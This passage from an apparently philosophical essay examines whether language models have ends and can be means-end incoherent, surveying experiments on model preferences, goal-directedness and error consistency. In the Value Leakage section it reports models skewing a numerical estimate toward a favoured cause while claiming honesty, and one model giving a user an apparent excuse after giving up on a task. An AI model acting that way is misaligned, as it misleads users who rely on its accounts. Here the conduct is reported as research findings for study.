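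The missing backup could have several non-rational explanations. The software might limit how much text the agent can write per turn and have cut it off just before it wrote the command, in which case the agent may well have intended to make the backup. Or training might have given the model a tendency to end its turn after writing a long plan, whatever the plan is about. We could test for this tendency by giving the agent the same job with plans of different lengths. If it makes the backup whenever the plan is short and omits it whenever the plan is long, however valuable the records are, the length of the plan explains the omission better than anything the agent wanted or believed.

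The agent may still have had the end of completing the migration, if that end explains most of its other behaviour. The depressed woman who couldn't bring herself to phone the clinic still seemed to have her end, even though she too was subject to a cause that had nothing to do with her reasons. Attributing ends to the agent is unnecessary only if we can explain the rest of its behaviour equally well without them.

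Pointing out that language models only predict the next word does not settle whether they have ends. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this move the "redescription fallacy". It treats the task that shaped a system in training as a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the further training that chatbots receive. They also note that a system's performance can fall short of its underlying competence because of an unrelated factor. A limit on the length of a turn is one example.

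### Systems that can't be fully coherent

Simon Goldstein has argued that language models face a deeper obstacle. According to Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the way models produce text guarantees that their answers and choices will sometimes be incoherent. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model assigns these probabilities to answering "yes":

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
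|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 |
| Is B true? | 0.4 |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 |

The probabilities are consistent, but if the software always gives the likelier answer, the model will output that A is false, that B is false, and that one of them is true.

Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C 70 per cent of the time each. If it makes the three choices independently, they will form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 21 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7). Someone could then charge it a small fee for each exchange until it was back where it started with less money. Goldstein calls such a model "money pumpable" and thinks this casts doubt on how far models can be agents.

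The argument applies mainly to choices that a model makes in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account and stay consistent with them. Goldstein distinguishes the "agent of the model" from the "agent of the context", which lasts only as long as the conversation. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the model has ends, but a weaker reason to doubt that the agent of the context does. It also concerns probabilities and preferences, and an agent can have circular preferences about holidays and still take the means to all its ends.

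Suppose a system couldn't comply with the instrumental principle. Kant thought that an imperative addresses a will that can follow it, which suggests that such a system wouldn't be irrational. Grace Helton makes a similar argument about belief. She argues that you believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind when there is strong evidence against it, and that you can't be obliged to do what you are unable to do. She concludes that something that can't change its mind has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models can change their minds during a conversation. Applied to ends, Helton's argument would imply that a system has ends only if it can take the means to them or give them up.

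A system that can never comply with the instrumental principle doesn't seem irrational when it violates it. A thermostat that fails to heat a room is broken, not irrational. But a system that can generally comply still seems irrational when it is unable to on one occasion. On Raz's view, incoherence is a kind of malfunction, and it remains one even if nobody can correct it at the time. People can't be perfectly coherent over a whole lifetime either, and we still call their particular lapses irrational. On the wide-scope reading, an agent is unable to comply only if it has no way to resolve the conflict. An agent that can't decide to make a backup can usually still give up on the migration.

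Removing an incoherence is not always an improvement either. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns it that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. It now holds a belief that it also believes is unjustified, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

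A wide-scope requirement forbids an agent from holding a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, but doesn't determine which of the two it should revise. Developers might prefer a narrow-scope rule that makes the agent drop the conclusion. Agolli argues that this could make the agent worse, because the process that keeps or abandons conclusions may use signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't access. Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessment agree could also backfire, because it might learn to approve of whatever it already believes.

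Similarly, in the backup example, whatever selects the agent's commands might respond to signs that a scheduled backup is about to run, while whatever writes its plans does not. Skipping the backup would then be a competent decision, and the mistake would be in the plan. If developers trained the agent to take every step it calls indispensable, it might also learn to call fewer steps indispensable. But in Agolli's example, both conflicting beliefs rest on evidence, so the conflict can be a useful sign that the agent should investigate further. An end, however, isn't evidence that a means is necessary, and an agent gains no information by knowingly neglecting the means. Agolli also asks whether the conflicting states belong to a single agent. If they don't, neither example is a case of incoherence.

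### Starting from pursuit

It is hard to establish that a model has an intention, so one might look for a version of the principle that doesn't start from one. Tenenbaum's version starts from the intentional pursuit of an end, and an agent's actions can be evidence of that pursuit. An agent that has locked the old database, copied half the tables and checked the copies seems to be pursuing the migration. Tenenbaum thinks of intentional actions mainly as bodily ones, but this isn't a serious obstacle, since a program's commands can also change things outside it.

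His theory also covers means that aren't indispensable. As Brunero sets it out, people pursuing an end are irrational if they know that nothing they are pursuing would be enough to achieve it. This seems useful for software agents, which can often do the same thing in several ways. But Brunero thinks there are counterexamples, and one is easy to construct. Suppose an agent is trying to fix a fault in a program. Rewriting the program would certainly fix it but would take a week, while a small patch would take a minute and probably work. An agent that tries the patch first knows it isn't yet pursuing a sufficient means, but it is behaving sensibly.

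Brunero's objection that people can be irrational before they begin to pursue an end is a bigger problem here. The agent that skipped the backup had written about the migration but hadn't started it. Tenenbaum replies that an action can begin with a gap, treating forming an intention as the limiting case of starting to act. On that view, we have to find out whether the agent had formed an intention, which we hoped to avoid. We would also have to find this out if we revised the theory, as Brunero considers doing, so that either an intention or a pursuit can bring an agent under the principle.

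Tenenbaum's version works better for an agent that has already copied half the tables, since we have some conduct to examine. But the pursuit still has to be intentional. A simple script could copy the same tables in the same order, and nobody would call the script irrational because its author left out the backup. To tell the agent from the script, we could lock one of the tables and see whether the agent looks for another way to copy it, or tell the agent that the migration is no longer needed and see whether it stops.

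## Experiments on outcomes that models say they prefer

In many experiments on language models' preferences, researchers begin by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers. They repeat the question for thousands of pairs and fit a ranking to the answers. Some have concluded from such rankings that models have values that could guide their behaviour. If so, a model should be more likely to take the means to an outcome it ranks high than to one it ranks low.

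### From pairwise choices to a ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. One option might be receiving a pet parrot, and the other AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The study asked about each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so they treated the value of each outcome as partly random. On this approach, known as a Thurstonian model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and its value on any occasion follows a normal distribution. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

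P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the choice is a coin toss. The larger the gap, the more predictable the choice.

For example, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted these average utilities to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

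| Outcome | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 60 humans saved | 2.05 |
| 60 giant pandas saved | 1.70 |
| 1 cockroach saved | −2.21 |

Suppose for simplicity that each outcome has a variance of ½, so the denominator is 1. The model should then choose the humans over the pandas with probability Φ(0.35), or about 64 per cent, and the pandas over the cockroach with probability Φ(3.91), which is over 99.9 per cent. In practice, researchers start with the choices they observed, find the averages and variances that best fit them, and test the result on pairs they had set aside.

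The formula uses only differences between utilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Zhou and Ackerman set it at the average of each list. The cockroach's negative score therefore means only that saving it ranks below the average outcome on the list, not that the model would rather let it die. For the same reason, no score separates the outcomes the model is trying to achieve from those it isn't.

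### Why some researchers saw values in the rankings

Mazeika and colleagues fitted rankings of 500 outcomes to the choices of 23 models. The rankings matched the choices of larger models more closely. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes. Some of the preferences were disturbing: the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

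Two of their experiments bear more directly on ends and means. In one, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, the first starting situation might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time, and the second only 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, the starting situations should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is good evidence that the rankings reflect information about what leads to what. But ranking something highly, whether as a means or for its own sake, is not the same as intending it. A student can value passing an entrance exam only because it leads to medical school, and still be undecided about taking it.

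In the other experiment, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But naming a painting is much like choosing "A" or "B", since the model doesn't have to do anything further. To find out whether a ranking motivates a model, one would want to see whether it does something else to bring about an outcome it prefers.

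### Offering preferred outcomes as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and fitted a separate ranking of outcomes for each model in each of four domains. Three domains concerned saving various numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth covered political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every domain.

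The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave the model each task twice, changing only the outcome, once to one from the top third of that model's ranking and once to one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the promises, judged which entry was better.

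The panel compared 8,400 pairs and declared a tie in more than half of them. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Models might simply have been unable to write any better, or the judges unable to notice. To rule this out, Zhou and Ackerman made three other comparisons with the same kind of competition:

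| What the first prompt had and the second lacked | First entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome (the second had a low-ranked one) | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" (the second had "skilled") | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause (the second had no sponsor or cause) | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and calling the model world-class improved it in 10. Entries written for a harmful cause were worse than entries written for no cause, even after the researchers removed refusals. Asking for effort made essays about 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer.

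One could object that both outcomes in most pairs were good. A translator would probably prefer saving 1,000 people to saving one, but might work equally hard for either. Zhou and Ackerman partly answered this by comparing the promises with a competition in which nothing was at stake. In that comparison too, higher-ranked outcomes did not lead to better work, even when the promise was to save 1,000 people. The preferred side also did not win steadily more often as the gap in utility grew, although it won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not identify "desires" of the kind that motivate people and animals.

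The experiment is well controlled, and its results make a large effect on the writing very unlikely. A small effect remains possible, since the interval extends to 53.6 per cent. The researchers also did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost.

### Where preferences do predict behaviour

Other experiments have found that preferences affect what models do, but mostly in different kinds of tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models about 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models for advice on donating. The advice closely followed the models' preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical orderings. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, although nobody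 had told them to act on their preferences.

The effects on the quality of the models' work were much weaker. The researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy was less than one percentage point higher for the most preferred entities than for the least preferred. On longer tasks using software tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

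Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs good work. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to make a model try harder. Either explanation fits the finding that models' advice closely follows the ranking, because recommending one charity over another is itself a choice between them, so a model can act on its preference just by expressing it.

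A task in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain in this way. The researchers gave an agent a Bitcoin wallet and told it to send a small sum to a recipient, such as an animal charity or the Chinese Communist Party. Every attempt returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the agent tried before giving up, leaving out refusals. In separate conversations, they asked the same model to rate how much it would like a donation to each recipient. The models tried more often for recipients they rated higher, with a correlation of 0.62 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude and Gemini models persisted longest when they could choose the recipient themselves.

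This exploratory experiment had fewer than twenty recipients, and they differ in many ways besides how much a model likes them. It is still the best evidence in these studies that a preference can affect how hard an agent works for an outcome. Its results may differ from those of the writing experiment because each error message gave the agent an explicit choice between trying again and stopping, which a model writing an essay never faces. Betley and colleagues also used more capable models, which may partly explain the difference.

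How directly the action determines the outcome may also matter. In another of their tasks, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most of the models gave different estimates depending on which side benefited the good cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate repeatedly until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. The model's answer alone decided where the money went, whereas the outcome of the writing competition also depended on judges and on rival entries that the model could not see.

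### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal, and researchers have made similar comparisons for language models. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then about particular cases, such as what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. Small changes to the case often led models to depart from the principle they had endorsed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that both kinds of question are hypothetical, and instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. One finding was that models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative.

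Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as privacy and truthfulness. In abstract comparisons, the models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48 per cent of the time. Excluding those answers made the stated rankings match the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas much more closely. But when models could also remain neutral in the dilemmas, the match disappeared for many of them. A complete ranking can therefore include many outcomes between which the model has no real preference. This matters less for Zhou and Ackerman's result, because they compared outcomes from opposite ends of each ranking.

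Models' reports of their priorities can also be a poor guide to their decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked the models to rate how bad each kind of error would be. These severity ratings accounted for 24 to 60 per cent of the models' decisions. Severity ratings inferred from the decisions accounted for 61 to 82 per cent, although some advantage was expected because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) avoid part of this problem by testing predictions in new situations. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires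 did not consistently predict how models played games about sharing resources, but preferences inferred from one game helped to predict play in the others.

### What the writing experiment shows about ends

In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models preferred that 1,000 people be saved, and they could have written better essays but didn't. This does not show that they were means-end incoherent, because the experiment establishes none of the three conditions for incoherence: that the models intended the end, that they had the relevant belief about the means, and that they did not intend the means.

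Ranking an outcome highly is different from intending it, as in the example of the month in Rome. The models said which outcome they would prefer but did not decide to save anyone. Later, in a different conversation, they received a writing task with a prize attached.

The researchers also did not show that the models believed better writing was necessary. A model might have expected its usual essay to win, or to lose however hard it tried. It might also have believed that it was already writing as well as it could. That last belief would have been false, since models wrote better when asked to make an effort, but a model could still have held it.

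The models may not have believed the promise either. A sponsor who will save 1,000 people from a terminal illness if an essay wins a competition is not very credible. The same kind of promise did affect the writing when the cause was harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a model could react to a harmful cause without believing that anyone would fund it. If training has taught it to avoid helping with such projects, merely reading about one might make its work worse.

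The models may also have intended to write better and failed, since people can try harder without producing anything better. This is the least serious of the gaps, because explicit requests for effort usually did improve the writing.

The result is more useful as evidence about whether the models had the preferred outcomes as ends. Dennett argued that we expect agents to do what serves their goals. If a model intended to save 1,000 people, believed the promise and thought that better writing would help, we should expect it to write better than when nothing was at stake. The models did not, so they probably lacked at least one of these attitudes. Without separate evidence about their beliefs, we can't tell which one. The null result is therefore evidence against the models having the end, but weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had shown that the models believed the promise.

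It is also evidence only that a model lacked a particular end in a particular conversation. A model that was indifferent to the prize could still have intended to write a good essay, as the user had asked.

Interpretationists should give the result considerable weight, because on their view attributing an end to a system has to make sense of what the system does. Representationalists could point out that Mazeika and colleagues predicted the utilities quite accurately from the models' internal activity. But if the relevant states affect only the answers to questions about preferences, they don't play the role of ends. The money transfers suggest that in some models a preference affects more than these answers, though nobody has shown that the same internal states are responsible.

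### An experiment that would meet the definition

Betley and colleagues' free-choice condition is a good starting point because the agent picks the recipient and then has to act to get the money there. But stopping after several errors isn't incoherent if the agent thinks a later attempt will be enough. In one run with a fixed recipient, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after three attempts, told the user that the network was congested, and offered to try again later.

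Suppose instead that the transfer works, but only if the agent confirms it. The agent chooses a charity and writes that it will get the donation to the charity tonight. The agent then learns from the payment service that the offer will expire when the session ends and that nobody else can confirm the transfer. The agent has a working command for confirming it.

Researchers could adapt the tests suggested for the migration to find out whether the agent has the end. They could disable the usual command and see whether the agent looks for another way to confirm, or tell it that the charity has already received the money and see whether it stops. If it did both, its behavior would be evidence of the end beyond its statements that it likes the charity.

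Researchers could examine the agent's beliefs by copying the conversation just before it ends the session and asking the copy what will happen if it doesn't now decide to confirm. The question might remind a person to act, but the original agent would never see it. Since a model's answers vary, the researchers would need to question several copies. They should also check whether the copies' behaviour fits their answers, because Yamin and colleagues found that models can describe their own priorities badly. For example, they could ask some copies to write to the charity about the donation. A copy that believed the offer was about to lapse and had no plan to confirm should not assure the charity that the money would arrive.

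The researchers would also have to check that the agent had not hit a length limit or decided to give up on the donation. If neither had happened and the agent still ended the session without confirming, while the copies consistently reported that the donation depended on deciding to confirm at that moment, it would be a much better candidate for means-end incoherence than any model in the writing competition.

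## Experiments on goals that models are given

Researchers can assign a model a goal, design a task in which some step is necessary to achieve it, and see whether the model takes that step, although an assigned goal isn't automatically one of the model's own ends.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash their car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car had to be at the car wash to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

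*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to "salience bias". The question mentions a short distance, which favours walking, but does not state that the car is needed. One model answered that the only reason to drive would be difficulty walking.

Washing the car is the user's end, so recommending a useless means to it does not by itself make the model instrumentally irrational. The model may have had a related end of its own, such as helping the user get the car washed. Even then, it would be incoherent only if it believed that it had to decide to recommend driving in order to help, and its answer suggests that it lacked this belief. The model surely had the general information that a car wash needs a car, but it seems not to have used that information in its answer.

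The wording around the question can change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short set of instructions for structured reasoning. All 100 answers recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there. The paper also tested the same instructions inside two longer prompts. None of the 20 answers to the first recommended driving, and six of the 20 answers to the second did. Seven answers to the second prompt mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven clearly recommended driving. The other five are closer to the missing backup, because they state the requirement and don't follow it, but they are still advice about someone else's goal. The scoring also relied on matching phrases, which can't establish that the model treated the requirement as settled.

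A model might correctly answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement, as when someone goes to the car wash to buy a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding option every time it was necessary, but also 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Human raters chose it unnecessarily about 10 per cent of the time. Models most often missed requirements like the one in the original question, where something has to be brought along. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

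### Having an ability and using it

A model that fails at a task may simply be unable to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this from failing to use abilities that the model has. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

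GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build a tower, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If the model could reach 18 cm by using its abilities fully but only reaches 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

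The researchers tested each of a model's abilities separately to estimate how well it would do if it used them fully. For example, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size in estimating every block's height and picked the two that seemed tallest.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. Models could measure them as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four tasks:

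- *Information gathering:* measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- *Plan and execute:* work out the two towers and build them, with a 20 per cent chance that the software replaces an action with a random one and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
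- *Combined:* do all of this without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. No model clearly reached a score of 1 on information gathering or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also showed a gap between ability and its use. They built towers to order almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

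One run looks a lot like the missing backup. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements but would proceed "for now". It then built towers that were not the best possible. In a run on a different task, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each before choosing correctly.

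But "I should probably measure again" is a weaker claim than "I will succeed only if I decide to measure again". A builder who measures each block once may still choose the best towers by luck, so further measurements help but aren't necessary. The model may also have been aiming only for a fairly good result. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained it to finish promptly, and that goal would compete with accuracy. A low score therefore shows that a model isn't doing all it can for the assigned goal, but it doesn't show that the model is means-end incoherent.

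To test whether long conversations caused the failures, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the failures. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still performed well below what its measured abilities allowed. The goal-directedness score assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model made little effort on the small tasks, the test would underestimate its abilities and make it look more goal-directed than it was.

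### A key, a door and a goal

The necessary step is clearer in an experiment by Arghal and colleagues, who had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid where it needed a key to get through a door. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The problem is the same as with the gift card. The model reliably takes the necessary means, but this may be partly because it tends to move towards keys whether or not it needs them.

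Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined the same model's choices more closely, using 200 runs and 3,194 decisions on a grid with 39 open squares, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each decision the model received the whole grid and was told whether it had the key, but had no record of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then chose to go up, down, left or right.

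The agent could make a bad move because it misjudged the situation, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to act on accurate beliefs and the right preferences. To separate these causes, the researchers first trained probes on the model's internal activity to detect the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each situation. This method looks for a set of values such that the model more often chooses moves that lead to situations with higher values.

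Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the probes assign to situation *s*, and let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the inferred value of where action *a* leads from *s*. If the model chooses action *c*, then

R = maxₐ Σₛ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *a*) − Σₛ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *c*)

I = Σₛ *q*(*s*) maxₐ *V*(*s*, *a*) − maxₐ Σₛ *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *a*).

R, the *belief-action gap*, is how much better the best action looks than the one the model chose, given the decoded beliefs. I, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning its exact situation before choosing.

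Here is an invented example with two possible situations and two moves:

| Situation | Probability | Value of going towards the key | Value of going towards the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no key | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| The agent has the key | 0.25 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected value | | 3 | 2 |

Going towards the key has the higher expected value, so if the model goes towards the door, R = 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that could first check whether it had the key would go towards the door if it did and towards the key if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. So I = 5 − 3 = 2. The model's choice falls short of this ideal by 3, of which 1 comes from not acting on its beliefs and 2 from its uncertainty.

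Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately. With reasoning, the average R fell by about 43 per cent, from 0.467 to 0.268, and the average I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The probes also became less accurate. Without reasoning, they were always right about whether the agent had the key, even in situations that were not in their training data, but after reasoning they were right 89.5 per cent of the time. So the model's choices came to fit its decoded beliefs better, but apparently not because it represented the grid more clearly. Perhaps reasoning helped it use the information it had to choose a move.

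The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through. These changes rarely came with a change in its view of the grid. At least one of its answers to questions about its situation became correct or incorrect in only 14 of 682 cases. Settling on a move this way resembles the commitment that Williams found lacking in the rhyming example. But the commitment is to a single move, and the model has no memory of it when it starts the next decision, so an intention to reach the goal would have to form again at every square.

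### Walking into a wall

In three of the decisions, the model chose to move into a wall and so stayed where it was. Okcu and colleagues gave it the same grid again, with parts of its original reasoning, and asked whether there was a wall in that direction. It correctly answered yes in all three cases.

The answers came from separate queries, so the model may not have been using the information when it moved, even though it could produce it when asked. The three decisions also came from a set of 13 that the researchers had assembled mainly to study failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

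Even if the model had the belief when it moved, it was not necessarily means-end incoherent. Bumping into a wall wastes a turn, but the agent can go another way on the next one. To be incoherent, it would also have to believe that it would reach the goal only if it chose a different direction *now*, for example because it was about to run out of turns.

Treating R as a measure of incoherence also has a more general problem. The researchers inferred the model's values from its actions, so R can only reveal departures from the model's usual pattern. If the model always avoided the key, the inferred values would favor avoiding it, and R could be small. R therefore can't be used to determine whether reaching the goal is one of the model's ends.

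The inferred values were not very accurate. When the model had reasoned, they predicted 45.2 per cent of its moves in situations the researchers had set aside, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect mistakes about what the model values. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the fall in R may not come entirely from better choices.

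Finally, as Friedman and Duede argued, a model may not believe the information that a probe can decode from it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how settled a model's choice was from its activity late in the reasoning. But when they edited that activity to favour a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than with random edits. The model usually did change its choice when they added a sentence endorsing its second-favourite move to its written reasoning. Other edits to the activity might have worked, so the model may still have been using the internal information, but these results are a reason not to call everything the probes find a belief.

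### Random lapses and consistent omissions

A model may leave out a necessary step once in a while or every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a way to measure the difference. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which isn't:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose an agent makes a backup in nine runs out of ten, and we score each run 1 if it makes the backup and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total error is 0.1. The error-incoherence is then 0.09/0.1, or 90 per cent. An agent that never makes a backup has an error-incoherence of zero, because it always fails in the same way.

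Error-incoherence is not the same as means-end incoherence, because an agent could intend to complete the migration, knowingly neglect the backup in every run, and still have an error-incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A blog post about the work gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

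A critical response, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the experiments didn't measure this. Error-incoherence can be very high in a model that makes hardly any errors, and it is zero in a broken model that always gives the same answer. The critic also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, but accepts that it would have been fair to report a result about task length. A reply, apparently from the researchers, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The criticism of the terminology is right, but the finding about length is still useful because it suggests that the same model would avoid many of its failures on long tasks if it tried again.

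Consistent omissions suggest that an agent lacks the end, while occasional ones suggest a lapse by an agent that has it. A model that makes the backup nine times out of ten can evidently do so, and it usually acts as though completing the migration were its end. But if each run is a separate conversation, the agent in the tenth run may never have formed the end, because an early random choice of words could have sent that run in a different direction. To call the omission a lapse, we would need evidence from the run itself, such as the agent having already locked the old database and checked that there was room for the new one.

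Consistent omissions also have several possible explanations. The model might lack the belief every time, training might have given it a habit of stopping after long plans, or it might be unable to take the step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failure on a difficult task is more likely to show a limit of ability than indifference to the goal. Testing each ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help distinguish the two.

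### How well the latest agents carry out long tasks

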